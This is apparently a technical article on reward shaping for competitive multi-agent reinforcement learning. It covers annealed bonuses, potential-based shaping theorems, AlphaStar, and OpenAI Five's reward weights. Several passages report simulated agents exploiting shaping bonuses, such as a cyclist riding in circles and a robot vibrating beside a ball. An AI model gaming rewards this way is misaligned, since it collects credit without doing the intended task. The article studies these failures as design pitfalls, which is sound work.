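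Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026) later found a similar problem in *Spherical Latent Motion Prior for Physics-Based Simulated Humanoid Control*, where they trained pairs of simulated humanoids to fight using three different rewards. With dense rewards for facing the opponent, staying close, moving and making contact, the fighters often stayed close together without throwing proper strikes. Adding a reward for human-like motion led to repetitive punching. Rewarding only hits and knockdowns produced more varied strikes, footwork and counters. Tan and colleagues judged this by watching the fights and did not report win rates, so the result is better evidence of fighting style than of strength.

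Tan and colleagues could leave out the dense rewards because their fighters could already move. All three versions used a motion prior, a network trained on about two hours of recorded human combat to turn simple commands into full-body movements. Agents can do much worse without such preparation. In *RoboStriker*'s (2026) humanoid boxing experiments, the full method, which trains in stages, won 98.5% of its matches against agents that had gone straight into self-play. The paper attributes those agents' failure to the sparse reward.

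A permanent reward term can also suit one opponent and not another. Kliem and Dasgupta (2023), in *Reward Shaping for Improved Learning in Real-time Strategy Game Play*, trained a defender in a capture-the-flag game between simulated boats. They added rewards for closing in on the attacker, penalties for approaching the edge of the field, or both. The defender generally learned faster with these terms. Its final score changed little against an attacker that followed a fixed route, but fell by about 20% against one that dodged. Making the added rewards twice as steep eliminated that drop, but the defender then did worse against the fixed-route attacker. Neither attacker was learning, whereas in self-play the opponent changes throughout training, so a fixed weight that helps early on may do harm later.

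### When a permanent bonus may be harmless

Bansal and colleagues tested only one permanent weight, a large one, so their result doesn't show whether a much smaller bonus would have done any damage.

Dong, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *From Hitter to Player*, used a small permanent bonus in simulated table tennis between humanoid robots. They first trained a controller to hit the ball to a chosen spot, then froze it and trained a second policy to choose among nine target regions. This policy received +1 for winning a point and −1 for losing it. It also received 0.02 for every legal return, and another 0.02 if the ball landed in the region it had chosen. The accuracy bonus faded to zero over the first 2,000 updates, while the bonus for legal returns stayed.

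With a discount factor of 0.99 per stroke, a table tennis player would need about 69 legal returns in one rally to earn as much from the permanent bonus as from winning a point immediately. A player that stops returning the ball loses the point, so the bonus and the game reward mostly favour the same behaviour. In Sumo, a humanoid would earn half the value of an immediate win by standing for only 138 steps, and it can stand without doing anything towards winning.

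The trained policy won 73% of its points against a rule that always aimed as far from the opponent as possible, which suggests the bonus did no serious harm. Dong and colleagues didn't train a version without the two bonuses, though, so the bonuses may have been unnecessary. The frozen controller could already return the ball, so even random targets would have produced rallies with a winner.

### What the agents learned from competition

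Once the dense reward was gone, Bansal and colleagues' agents developed skills it had never rewarded. Humanoid wrestlers adopted a stable fighting stance and used their heads to knock opponents over. In one run, a wrestler learned to charge, and its opponent learned to step aside at the edge of the ring. Blockers raised an arm to stop the runner, and runners learned to duck under it. Kickers moved quickly from side to side to mislead the defender.

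Some of this skill carried over to a task without an opponent. Bansal and colleagues exposed two humanoids to gusts of simulated wind, one trained in Sumo and the other trained alone to walk. In the weakest wind, the wrestler stayed up for 372 steps on average and the walker for 179. In the strongest, the averages were 123 and 95. Neither had trained in wind, but the comparison somewhat favours the wrestler because resisting a push is closer to wrestling than to walking.

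The choice of opponents also mattered. In humanoid Sumo, Bansal and colleagues trained agents against the newest opponent, versions from the more recent half of training, or versions from all of training. Against agents trained in other ways, these agents won on average 25%, 63% and 35% of the time, respectively. For ants, versions from all of training worked best. Bansal and colleagues suggest the difference arises because an untrained ant still gets in the way on a small arena, whereas an untrained humanoid falls over. If agents need a long time to learn basic skills, a designer may therefore want to leave their earliest versions out of the pool of opponents.

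Bansal and colleagues also found that kickers did not learn to kick when the positions of the ball and the players varied widely from the start of training. But when the ball was always in the same place, kickers learned to kick only from there. They solved this by starting with a little variation and increasing it during training, which is another way of giving temporary help.

### Bonuses for a convincing save

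In Kick and Defend, Bansal and colleagues gave the defender 500 points for touching the ball and another 500 for still standing after a save, and they deducted 1000 points if it left the goal area. All three terms were part of the game reward and were never annealed.

A defender that lets in a goal earns neither of the two bonuses, although it keeps the 5 points per step for standing. The bonuses can still affect how many goals it lets in. A save is worth 1000 without the bonuses and 2000 with both, and a goal against the defender is worth −1000. A style of defending that saves 90% of shots and never earns a bonus has an average reward of 800. A style that earns both bonuses with every save reaches the same average by saving only 60% of shots. A defender could therefore increase its reward by choosing the second style even if it let in nearly four times as many goals.

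Bansal and colleagues wanted the defending to look realistic, which was a reasonable aim for a demonstration of physical skills. They did not report whether the bonuses led to fewer saves. Someone who wanted the best possible goalkeeper would need to compare its save rate with and without the bonuses.

### Human games as a guide in StarCraft II

Standing and walking are easy to reward because a designer can describe them in a line or two. What a beginner should do in a complex strategy game is much harder to describe, so Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, used recordings of human games to show it. Their agent, AlphaStar, was rated above 99.8% of ranked human players.

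In StarCraft II, players gather resources, construct buildings and armies, and try to destroy all of the opponent's buildings. Vinyals and colleagues describe how an agent that has learned to fight with ground units can get stuck using them. Aircraft could be better, but the agent would have to follow a precise series of steps to build them and practice a good deal with them. Its first attempts will probably go worse than fighting with ground units, so it learns to avoid aircraft. Self-play doesn't necessarily help, because the agent's opponents also lack experience with aircraft.

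AlphaStar's network first learned to imitate human players in 971,000 recorded games. During reinforcement learning, it then received a penalty when its action probabilities differed from those of the imitation network, and rewards for following a strategy from a randomly selected human game.

One of these rewards compared AlphaStar's build order, the sequence of the first 20 buildings and units a player makes, with the human's. It depended on the edit distance between the two, which is the number of changes needed to turn one into the other. Another compared which units, buildings and upgrades had appeared during the whole game. Each reward was active with a probability of 25%, and AlphaStar learned a separate value function for each. The game reward was +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, with no discounting.

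Vinyals and colleagues measured the effect of the human data in a smaller experiment, with one map, one pairing of the game's three factions and at most 10 billion training steps. On their Elo scale, a player that never acts is rated 0, and the weakest built-in opponent they tested is rated 418.

| Use of human data | Elo |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only, without reinforcement learning | 936 |
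| Reinforcement learning that starts from the imitation network | 1,020 |
| The same, plus the penalty for departing from it | 1,400 |
| The same, plus human strategies to follow | 1,540 |

Without human data, the agent remained weaker than the built-in beginner. Imitation made the largest difference. Reinforcement learning then added only 84 rating points, and adding a penalty for straying from human play raised the rating by another 380. Without the penalty, the agent may have lost much of the variety it had learned from people before it could use that variety.

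The human strategies added 140 points, but the rewards for following them may not account for all of that gain, because the same step also gave the network the chosen strategy as an input, which could have helped by itself. The experiment also does not prove that StarCraft II requires human data. Its runs were all shorter than AlphaStar's full training, and the agent that Straka and colleagues trained for Generals.io became superhuman starting from random weights, though in a simpler game.

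AlphaStar's rewards for following human strategies stayed throughout training, but they did not trap it as the standing bonus trapped the wrestlers. The target strategy changed from game to game, so no single strategy always earned the reward. In some games AlphaStar had no target and could choose its own strategy, and Vinyals and colleagues ran it this way in its matches against people. By contrast, an agent that has learned to stand for a bonus has no input that indicates when the bonus no longer applies.

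These rewards also spare the designer from deciding what each building is worth, since the human players have already made those choices. But the designer needs a large collection of good games. If none exists, as may happen with a new game or an unusual body, a simple dense reward used for a limited time is more practical.

### How long the help should last

The 10–15% of training that Bansal and colleagues gave to the dense reward is a poor rule for other projects. *CompetEvo* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) used the same formula for animals with four, six or eight legs, some of which could also change the shape of their limbs during training. The weight of the dense reward reached zero after 1,000 iterations, which was half of training in Sumo and all of it in Run to Goal. Each iteration used only 50,000 steps, so this larger share of training amounted to about 50 million steps, a quarter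 of the 205 million that Bansal and colleagues used for annealing in the same two contests. How long an agent needs the dense reward depends on its body and the learning algorithm, and the percentage also depends on how long the designer trains it afterwards.

Before introducing the contest reward, Huang and colleagues trained their animal agents for about 100 iterations to move quickly, efficiently and in the right direction. Without this training, the eight-legged spider could learn to avoid the physical contest in Run to Goal by jumping over its opponent. The jump won races, so in this case the training served partly to keep the agents playing the intended game.

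A designer can also lower the weight of the extra reward as an agent improves. In Pommerman, players use bombs to open paths and eliminate opponents. *Multi-Agent Training for Pommerman* (2024) describes agents that first received a dense reward for exploring the map. The weight of this reward fell as their performance improved and had reached zero by the time self-play began. This method lets slow learners keep the reward for longer, whereas a fixed schedule could have removed it from runs like the two late starters in Generals.io before they had learned anything. Progress should be measured by results in the game itself, such as the share of matches with a winner or the win rate against a weak fixed opponent, because an agent can collect the extra reward without getting closer to a win, as a wrestler can by earning the full standing bonus.

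Some designers change the reward in stages. In an earlier version of Lux AI, the player with more city tiles at the end of the game won. *Emergent collective intelligence from massive-agent cooperation and competition* (2023) began with dense rewards for basic skills, then switched to a single reward at the end of each game, equal to the square root of the difference in city tiles. A lead of 1 tile earned 1 point, and a lead of 16 earned 4. In the final stage, agents received only +1 or −1. The middle stage still rewarded larger leads more and penalized narrow defeats less after the dense rewards had been removed.

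In some contests, agents can learn to win without extra rewards. *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing* (2025) reports that agents trained with a sparse competitive reward won an average of 91% of simulated drone races against opponents that included agents trained with dense rewards. When agents trained alone, a sparse reward was not often better than a dense one, so competition seems to have supplied much of the guidance. The advantage was smaller on one simple track, where the competitive agents won only 62% of races against agents trained alone with a sparse reward.

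An extra reward is probably no longer useful if agents keep earning more from it while their results against a fixed set of opponents stop improving. A rise in draws is another warning sign, particularly if both players' total rewards go up together. The designer can check by copying the agents, removing the extra reward for one copy and training both for the same time. If the copy without the extra reward then wins their matches, the reward was already hindering the agents.

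If the designer removes the extra reward too early, agents begin to lose the basic skill, for example by falling over more often, and few games produce a winner. The designer can return to a version saved before the change and reduce the reward's weight more slowly. A short drop in performance is not enough evidence that the reward was removed too early, because agents may need time to adjust. It is more worrying if matches between current agents still have no winner after several times as long as the skill first took to appear, because the game reward then gives agents almost nothing to relearn it from.

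## Shaping terms that leave the equilibria unchanged

A designer who plans to remove an extra reward has to judge when the agents can do without it. The alternative is a reward that can stay for good because it doesn't change which policies are best. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found the form such a reward must have for a single agent. The designer first chooses a potential, a function Φ that gives every state a score for how promising it looks. Whenever the agent moves from a state s to the next state s′, it receives the game reward plus

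F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor. This is potential-based shaping. Leaving aside the discount, the agent gains by moving to a more promising state and pays the same amount back if it returns.

Many failures of reward shaping come from bonuses that no later penalty cancels. Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024) describe two examples in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*. A simulated cyclist rewarded for moving towards a goal learned to ride in small circles, because it lost nothing while riding away. A soccer robot rewarded for touching the ball learned to stand next to it and vibrate. If the cyclist's reward had been the change in a potential measuring closeness to the goal, with no discounting, it would have lost exactly as much riding away as it gained riding towards the goal.

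### Why the best policy stays the same

Suppose a game passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to a final state s_N. The first step adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) to the return. The second step adds γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁), which the learner discounts once, giving γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁). The two γΦ(s₁) terms cancel. The same happens at every later state, so the shaping rewards for the whole game add up to

γ^N Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀).

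If the final state has a potential of zero, the discounted shaping rewards sum to −Φ(s₀), the negative of the starting state's potential. For example, take γ = 0.9 and a short game whose states have potentials of 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 and finally 0. The three shaping rewards are 0.25, −0.23 and −0.3. After discounting, they sum to 0.25 − 0.207 − 0.243 = −0.2. Any other route from the same start would also give −0.2, so the agent cannot raise its return by choosing a route for its shaping rewards.

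The same sum applies from any point in the game. Let Q(s, a) be the expected return from taking action a in state s and playing as well as possible afterwards. Shaping changes this to Q(s, a) − Φ(s). Since Φ(s) doesn't depend on the action, the best action in each state stays the best, by the same margin.

### The discount factor and the final state

The cancellation requires shaping and learning to use the same discount factor. If the shaping term uses γ′ and the learning algorithm uses γ, the agent keeps an extra (γ′ − γ)Φ(s′) at every step, which is a bonus for being in high-potential states. In *SAT-MARL*, Ritz, Phan and colleagues (2020) knowingly accepted this mismatch when they trained up to eight agents in a simulated factory. They used 1.0 for shaping and, in most experiments, 0.95 for learning, so the agents kept an extra 0.05Φ(s′) at each step.

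Ritz and colleagues judged the practical effect of the mismatch negligible, but their experiments are a weak test of it. Their agents were rewarded only with differences in potential, so there was no separate game reward whose best policy the mismatch could have distorted. Using the same factor in both places takes no extra work, so a designer has little reason to risk a mismatch.

The final state must also have a potential of zero, because agents can influence where a game ends. Suppose a win is worth +1, a loss −1 and a draw when time runs out 0, without discounting. A player whose potential is 0.6 can wait for the draw and keep its potential, or launch a decisive attack that leaves its potential at 0.6 if it wins and −0.6 if it loses. If the final potential is set to zero, the attack is worthwhile when its chance of success is above 50%. Otherwise, waiting is worth 0.6, winning 1.6 and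 losing −1.6, so the shaping term makes the player too cautious by raising the required chance to about 69%.

The remedy, which Forbes and colleagues credit to Grzes (2017), is to set the potential to zero at the last step however the episode ends, including when it runs out of time. A winner whose potential was 0.5 just before the end then receives +1 − 0.5 on the last step, which a designer reading the training log might mistake for a bug. Without that deduction, the agent would keep the shaping reward it had collected along the way. Clipping the combined reward to a fixed range, as some training code does, can also stop the shaping rewards from cancelling out.

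### From one agent to several

Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, proved that potential-based shaping doesn't change the Nash equilibria when several agents learn. If the other players' strategies stay fixed, they are part of the environment for player i, and the shaping rewards cancel as they do for a single agent. Whatever the players do, shaping lowers player i's return by Φᵢ(s₀), the player's potential at the starting state. Player i's best responses therefore stay the same. Since an equilibrium consists of best responses, the equilibria stay the same too, however many players receive a shaping term.

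Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2011), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, proved this by a different method and added a converse. In symbols, the strategies π* form an equilibrium if, for every player i, every state s and every alternative strategy πᵢ,

Vᵢ(s; πᵢ*, π₋ᵢ*) ≥ Vᵢ(s; πᵢ, π₋ᵢ*).

Here Vᵢ is player i's expected return and π₋ᵢ* is the other players' strategies. Potential-based shaping subtracts Φᵢ(s) from both sides, so the inequality holds after shaping exactly when it held before. Each player can have a different potential, and the game need not be zero-sum. In a zero-sum game, a designer can shape only one player's rewards. The rewards at a given step may then not sum to zero, but the shaped player's return shifts only by an amount that no player's actions can change.

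The converse is that no other kind of term is safe in every game. If a term can't be written as γΦᵢ(s′) − Φᵢ(s), there is some game in which adding it changes the equilibrium. Lu and colleagues construct one with three states, A, B and C, in which only player 1's choice matters. From A, the player can go straight to C, where nothing more happens, or take a detour through B. The difference between the shaping rewards on the two routes is

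Δ = F(A, B) + γF(B, C) − F(A, C).

For a potential-based term, Δ is zero. If Δ is positive and the game gives a reward of Δ/2 for the direct route and nothing for the detour, the direct route is better by Δ/2 without shaping and worse by Δ/2 with it. For example, a bonus of 0.2 for entering B would draw the player away from a direct route worth 0.1. If Δ is negative, shaping can instead switch the player's preference from the detour to the direct route.

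Bonuses that aren't potential-based can also be harmless in some games. In table tennis, the small permanent bonus for legal returns mostly favoured the same play as winning points did. But a designer has to check such a bonus against the particular game, whereas a potential-based term needs no such check.

Other forms of shaping can also be safe in restricted classes of games. *ARMS* (2026) replaces each player's reward with one that ranks all possible courses of play in the same order, which preserves best responses in a deterministic game. Keeping the order is not enough when outcomes depend on chance, including when an opponent randomises. Suppose a safe move earns 0.4, while a risky one earns 1 or 0 depending on the opponent's coin toss. The risky move is better because it earns 0.5 on average. Raising the safe reward to 0.6 keeps the three outcomes in the same order but makes the safe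 move better. Preserving the order therefore doesn't guarantee the same equilibria in games such as matching pennies, where players randomise in equilibrium.

### An ordinary bonus in matching pennies

In matching pennies, we can calculate exactly how an ordinary bonus changes the equilibrium. Suppose the designer pays Even, who wins when the coins match, an extra 0.5 for showing heads, whatever Odd shows. Let q be the probability that Odd shows heads. On average, heads now earns Even 2q − 1 + 0.5, and tails earns 1 − 2q. These are equal at equilibrium, so q falls from 0.5 to 0.375. Even still shows heads half the time, because Odd's payoffs haven't changed.

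Odd now plays badly in the original game. An opponent who always shows tails wins 62.5% of rounds and loses 37.5%, for an average gain of 0.25 per round. This gain is Odd's exploitability, the amount a best-responding opponent can win against a fixed strategy.

| Reward added to matching pennies | Even shows heads | Odd shows heads | Odd's exploitability in the original game |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% | 0 |
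| Even receives 0.5 for heads | 50% | 37.5% | 0.25 |
| Even receives 0.5 for heads, and Odd pays it | 50% | 37.5% | 0.25 |
| Even receives 0.5 for heads and pays it back when the coins are revealed | 50% | 50% | 0 |

Charging the bonus to Odd makes the game zero-sum again but does not restore the original equilibrium. Odd pays 0.5 whenever Even shows heads, whichever coin Odd shows, so the charge gives Odd no reason to change its play. Even still has the same extra incentive to show heads, and Odd still has to offset it by showing heads less often.

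The last row of the table is the potential-based version, without discounting. Each round has two steps. Even first puts down a covered coin, and then both players reveal their coins. The state in which Even's covered coin shows heads has a potential of 0.5, and every other state has a potential of zero. Even gains 0.5 for putting down heads and loses it at the reveal, so the shaping reward totals zero for either choice.

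### The potential for Generals.io

A useful potential needs to be a reasonable guide to who is winning. In their comparison of agents with and without shaping, Straka and colleagues used

Φ(s) = 0.3 clip(log(a/a′) / log 1.6) + 0.3 clip(log(l/l′) / log 1.3).

The player's army and land totals are a and l, and the opponent's are a′ and l′. The clip function limits each ratio of logarithms to between −1 and 1. The army part therefore reaches its maximum of 0.3 when the player has 60% more units than the opponent, and the land part reaches its maximum when the player has 30% more cells.

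Suppose a player has 120 units and 50 cells, and its opponent has 100 units and 40 cells. The table gives the player's potential now and after each of two possible investments, with the opponent's totals unchanged.

| Position | Units | Cells | Army part | Land part | Φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 120 | 50 | 0.116 | 0.255 | 0.372 |
| After spending 10 units to gain 2 cells | 110 | 52 | 0.061 | 0.300 | 0.361 |
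| After spending 45 units to capture a castle | 75 | 51 | −0.184 | 0.278 | 0.094 |

With γ = 1, as in these experiments, the shaping reward is the change in potential. Gaining the two cells gives a reward of about −0.01, because the loss of units slightly outweighs the gain in land. The land part also reaches its maximum at 52 cells, so another cell would add nothing unless the opponent's land grew.

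The castle shows more clearly why the form matters. Capturing it earns about −0.28, a large penalty for what may be a good move, since a castle produces a new unit every other turn. But if the army later grows back to 120 units and the other totals stay the same, the player recovers the whole penalty. An ordinary penalty for losing units would never be returned, and it could teach the agent to leave castles alone. Straka and Schmid's earlier potential counted castles directly, giving their ratio a weight of 0.4, with 0.3 each for land and army.

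The logarithms keep the shaped game zero-sum. Swapping the two players flips the sign of log(a/a′), so one player's shaping gain on each turn equals the other's loss. Both players also start with equal armies and land, so the starting potential is zero and each player's shaping rewards sum to zero over a whole game.

Lu and colleagues point out that the ideal potential would be the expected return at equilibrium. Shaping would then reduce the value of every state to zero, and an agent could find its best move by comparing immediate rewards. These values are unknown until the game is solved, but designers can still use the idea to judge a potential. If a win is worth +1 and a loss −1, a potential of 0.37 corresponds to about a 69% chance of winning, and the maximum of 0.6 to an 80% chance. A designer with recorded games can compare these percentages with how often players in such positions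 won.

### Which equilibrium the agents reach

Many games have several equilibria, and preserving them all doesn't determine which one the agents will find. Devlin and Kudenko demonstrated this with a two-agent coordination game. The first agent can choose a safe option that earns 9. Otherwise, each agent picks one of two actions at the same time, and they earn 10 if they match but lose 10 if they don't. The game has three equilibria: playing safe, and matching on either action.

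Devlin and Kudenko trained pairs of agents 100 times for each kind of reward. Without shaping, the agents learned to match in 72% of runs. When the matched state had a high potential, the share rose to 100%. When the mismatched state had the high potential instead, the share fell to 0%, and the agents always settled on the safe option. Even this misleading potential didn't make the agents settle on mismatching, because mismatching is not an equilibrium.

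A final group received ordinary bonuses, including 30 for reaching the mismatched state. These agents did learn to mismatch, because the bonus outweighed the loss of 10. A bad ordinary bonus can thus change the game that agents are solving, whereas a bad potential can lead them to a poor solution of the original game.

The potential had such a strong influence because it acts as an initial guess about each state's value. Devlin and Kudenko proved that a Q-learning agent with potential-based shaping behaves like an unshaped agent whose initial estimates for each state are higher by Φ(s), provided it chooses actions by comparing their estimated values. Experience gradually corrects the guess, but it may already have steered both agents towards one equilibrium. This matters less in two-player zero-sum games, where all equilibria have the same expected payoff, than in games where players can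 gain by cooperating.

### What happens before the agents reach an equilibrium

The theorems concern the game's equilibria but don't establish how a learning algorithm reaches them. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that a potential can leave the optimal policies unchanged and still improve or worsen learning over any finite time. Ritz and colleagues add that deep Q-networks, which use neural networks to estimate returns, are not proven to reach the best policy even without shaping.

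A closer look at the value function shows how shaping can affect training without changing its goal. After each move, many algorithms compare what happened with what the value function had predicted, by calculating

reward + γ × (prediction for the new state) − (prediction for the old state).

An untrained value function predicts roughly zero everywhere, so without shaping this difference is close to zero until the game ends. With shaping it is close to γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), as if the value function had already learned to predict Φ. Once it has learned the shaped return, however, its prediction for each state is V(s) − Φ(s), where V(s) is the expected return without shaping. Substituting this gives

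r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ[V(s′) − Φ(s′)] − [V(s) − Φ(s)] = r + γV(s′) − V(s).

Once the value function is accurate, the potential cancels out, and the agent learns from a move just as it would have without shaping. A potential therefore helps or misleads mainly while the value function is still poor. This may partly explain why the shaped agents' average lead in Generals.io shrank as training went on.

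The effect can be large in a training run of realistic length, as it was for Straka and Schmid's agents. Their unshaped agent lost most of its games against the shaped one. An agent at equilibrium cannot lose on average in a symmetric zero-sum game, so the unshaped agent had not reached equilibrium, and the shaped agent may not have either. The theorem is consistent with this result but doesn't show which agent would be stronger, so a designer still has to test a potential-based term like any other.

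### Potentials that change during training

Sometimes a designer wants to revise the potential while the agents are learning, perhaps because a better estimate of who is winning has become available. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, proved that this also leaves the equilibria unchanged if the term has the form

F(s, t, s′, t′) = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t),

where t and t′ are the times at which the agent arrived in the two states. The agent must pay back the same score that it received on arrival, even if the potential has changed in the meantime. If the program instead looks up the old state's score again after the change, the two amounts no longer cancel and the agent keeps the difference.

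Agents can converge even if the potential never does. In one experiment, Devlin and Kudenko gave each state a new random potential between 0 and 50 every time an agent entered it. A single agent in a maze still learned the shortest route of 41 steps, though more slowly than without shaping. They also tried random potentials in a version of the coordination game where the safe option earned 5. Unshaped agents learned to match less than 10% of the time, and agents with random potentials learned to match more often. The random potentials contained no information about the game, so they must have helped by changing how the agents explored. None of the agents settled on mismatching, even when the potentials favoured it.

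These results also cover annealing, where the designer fades out a potential by multiplying it by a weight that falls during training. The weighted potential is another changing potential, so the equilibria stay the same as long as each state's potential keeps the weight it had when the agent entered that state.

Some algorithms store past steps and learn from them again later. According to *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, they can recompute a stored step's shaping reward with the current potential, but they must then use that potential for both states. The step then has the same form as under a fixed potential.

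Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Based Generic Potential Function for Policy Alignment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, used a changing potential to make simulated football look more human. They drew each game state as an image and used CLIP, a model that scores how well an image fits a text, to compare it with an instruction about cooperative attacking play. The score was the potential, which was set to zero at the end of the match. During training, a larger model selected each new instruction from a prepared list, based on replays. Ma and colleagues report more wins and more human-like play.

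Because this method provably leaves the equilibria unchanged, if unnatural football is the best way to win without shaping, it remains the best way under any potential. The term can steer agents towards one of several equally good styles or influence agents that are still learning, but it gives them no lasting reason to give up an advantage in order to look more natural. A designer who wants them to do so has to change the game's incentives with a term that is not potential-based.

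### Turning any bonus into potential form

Designers often have a useful bonus that isn't a difference between potentials, such as a reward for visiting unfamiliar states. Forbes and colleagues convert such bonuses by letting the potential depend on the agent's whole history, not just the current state. The basic version, called PBIM, gives the agent its bonuses as usual and subtracts them all at the end of the episode, with an adjustment for discounting. Without discounting, an agent that has collected bonuses of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1 loses 0.6 on the last step.

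With discounting, the penalty that cancels a bonus can be very large if it comes much later. At γ = 0.99, cancelling a one-point bonus received 500 steps before the end takes a penalty of about 152 points. A more general version, GRM, can spread the penalties over earlier steps. Forbes and colleagues proved that both versions preserve the best policies, as long as a bonus doesn't depend on what the agent does later. In two small single-agent environments, the methods kept agents from settling on a worse policy and sometimes sped up training. The cancellation works for each player separately when the others' strategies are fixed, so the argument should carry over to games, but these experiments did not test that.

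Converting a bonus into a potential is easy to get wrong. Forbes and colleagues describe an earlier method by Harutyunyan and colleagues (2015), which used a potential that depended on actions as well as states. Behboudian and colleagues (2022) later proved that this method preserved the original game's best choice only for the first action of an episode, so later actions could still be worse. Their replacement, PIES, lowers the weight of the bonus to zero during training, much as Bansal and colleagues did with the dense reward for their wrestlers. This is simpler than cancelling out the bonus, but the agents have to finish training without it.

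A designer can also redistribute the game reward instead of adding a bonus. In *Agent-Temporal Credit Assignment for Optimal Policy Preservation in Sparse Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Kapoor, Swamy and colleagues (2024) trained a network to divide a team's final reward among the time steps and players that contributed to it. They proved that such a division can be equivalent to potential-based shaping, in which case it gives agents more frequent feedback without changing the best policies.

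## Sharing and balancing shaped rewards in team games

When teams compete, a designer must decide who receives each reward as well as what to reward. Suppose one player captures a tower while its teammates hold off the defenders. If only the player who captures the tower is rewarded, its teammates have no reason to keep holding off the defenders. If everyone on the team receives the same reward, each player finds it harder to tell whether its own actions helped.

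OpenAI faced this problem from 2018 to 2019, when it trained OpenAI Five to play five-against-five Dota 2. Five copies of one network each controlled a hero. A team wins by destroying the ancient, the central building in the other team's base. Creeps march towards the enemy base along three lanes, which towers protect. In April 2019, OpenAI Five beat the reigning world champions, OG, in both games of a best-of-three match.

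### The terms and their weights

*Dota Reward Function* (2018), by dfarhi, lists the reward weights OpenAI was using in July 2018. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) lists the weights from the finished project. Team members who knew the game well chose the reward terms at the start and made only small changes later.

| Event | July 2018 | 2019 |
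|---|---|---|
| Gaining 100 gold | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Gaining 100 experience points | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Recovering from no health to full health | 2 | 2 |
| Recovering from no mana (energy for spells) to full | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Last hit on an enemy creep | 0.16 | −0.16 |
| Last hit on a creep of one's own side | 0.2 | 0.15 |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| Dying | −1 | −1 |
| Destroying a tower | 2.25 to 4.5 | 2.25 to 4.5 |
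| Destroying a barracks | 6 | 6 |
| Destroying the ancient and winning | 10 | 10 |

Every hero on the team receives the rewards for buildings and for winning, but the other rewards in the table go only to the hero involved. By 2019, OpenAI had also added small rewards for spending gold, a bonus for gaining a valuable item called the Aegis, and a penalty for losing the courier, which carries items to the heroes.

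Attackers receive two-thirds of a building's reward gradually as it loses health, and the rest when it falls. A tower worth 2.25 therefore gives 1.5 for damage and 0.75 for its destruction, so the attackers earn something even if they have to retreat.

Health counts for more when a hero has little of it left. If x is the fraction of health remaining, the health score is

2 × (x + 1 − (1 − x)⁴) / 2.

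A hero loses 0.56 in reward when its health falls from full to half, and another 1.44 when it falls from half to zero, so it has a stronger incentive to avoid damage when its health is low.

The strangest entry is the penalty for killing an enemy hero, which has a weight of −0.6. A kill also brings gold and experience, which already earn rewards. If a hero gains 300 gold and 200 experience from a kill, these are worth 2.2 points. The penalty reduces this to 1.6, so the agent is still rewarded for the kill. Without the penalty, the agent might chase kills and neglect towers.

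The same reasoning applies to the 2019 weight for last hits. Berner and colleagues put the total reward for a last hit at about 0.4 after the deduction of 0.16, which implies about 0.56 from gold and experience. With the positive weight in the 2018 list, the same last hit would have earned about 0.72. A designer who copied only the table could mistake either negative number for an error, because a term's weight can be understood only together with the other rewards for the same event.

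### Stopping the teams from profiting together

Both teams can collect gold and experience at the same time, so under these weights they could do well by leaving each other alone. The wrestlers of Bansal and colleagues had the same incentive when both earned points for standing. OpenAI removed it by subtracting the enemy team's average reward from each hero's reward:

corrected reward = hero's reward − mean reward of the five enemies.

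If all ten heroes earn 1 point from collecting gold peacefully, each hero's corrected reward is 0. If one team's heroes earn 1 each and the other's earn 0.4, the corrected rewards are 0.6 and −0.6. The ten corrected rewards always add up to zero.

The correction also rewards defence without a separate term. When a team loses a tower, its heroes lose as much as the attackers gain, so defending the tower is worth as much as destroying it. Similarly, an enemy that dies at half health loses 1 point for the death and 1.44 for its remaining health. Subtracting the enemy team's average gives each hero on the killer's team a fifth of that loss, or 0.49 points. The killer in the earlier example therefore earns about 2.1 points in total, even after the deduction for the kill.

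Making the rewards zero-sum removes the incentive for a truce, but the two teams may still play differently than they would for the win alone. In matching pennies, subtracting one player's bonus from the opponent's reward made the rewards add up to zero but did not restore the original equilibrium. The correction also doesn't stop teammates from competing. Two heroes on the same side can still fight over a last hit, since only one receives the gold.

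### Scaling rewards over the course of a game

Heroes grow much stronger during a game. A hero that struggles to kill one creep at the start may later kill many with a single blow, and so earns far more reward per minute. Learning would then concentrate on the late game, although early mistakes can be hard to recover from. OpenAI therefore multiplied rewards by

0.6^(T / 10 minutes),

where T is the time since the game began. A reward keeps 60% of its value at 10 minutes, 36% at 20 and about 13% at 40.

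dfarhi describes this factor as applying to all rewards, including the win. The agent's return from step t is then

cᵗ (r₀ + γc r₁ + (γc)² r₂ + …),

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the unscaled rewards from that step onwards, and c is the scaling factor for one step. The cᵗ in front doesn't depend on what the agent does next, so the best policy is the same as with unscaled rewards and a smaller discount factor, γc. OpenAI Five acted 7.5 times per second. With γ = 0.9997, a future reward would normally lose half its value in about 5.1 minutes, and with the scaling it loses half in about 3.7. Scaling every reward therefore makes the agent more short-sighted as well as giving the early game more weight in training.

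By 2019, OpenAI had exempted the reward for winning or losing from the decay over game time, so winning matters more relative to the other rewards as the game goes on. For a hero that keeps all its own rewards, the 5-point win bonus is worth as much as 833 gold at the start of the game and about 8,300 gold at 45 minutes. Winning also brings 5 points for damaging the ancient. The exemption suits long games because a team that is ahead should eventually stop collecting gold and end the game.

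### Team spirit

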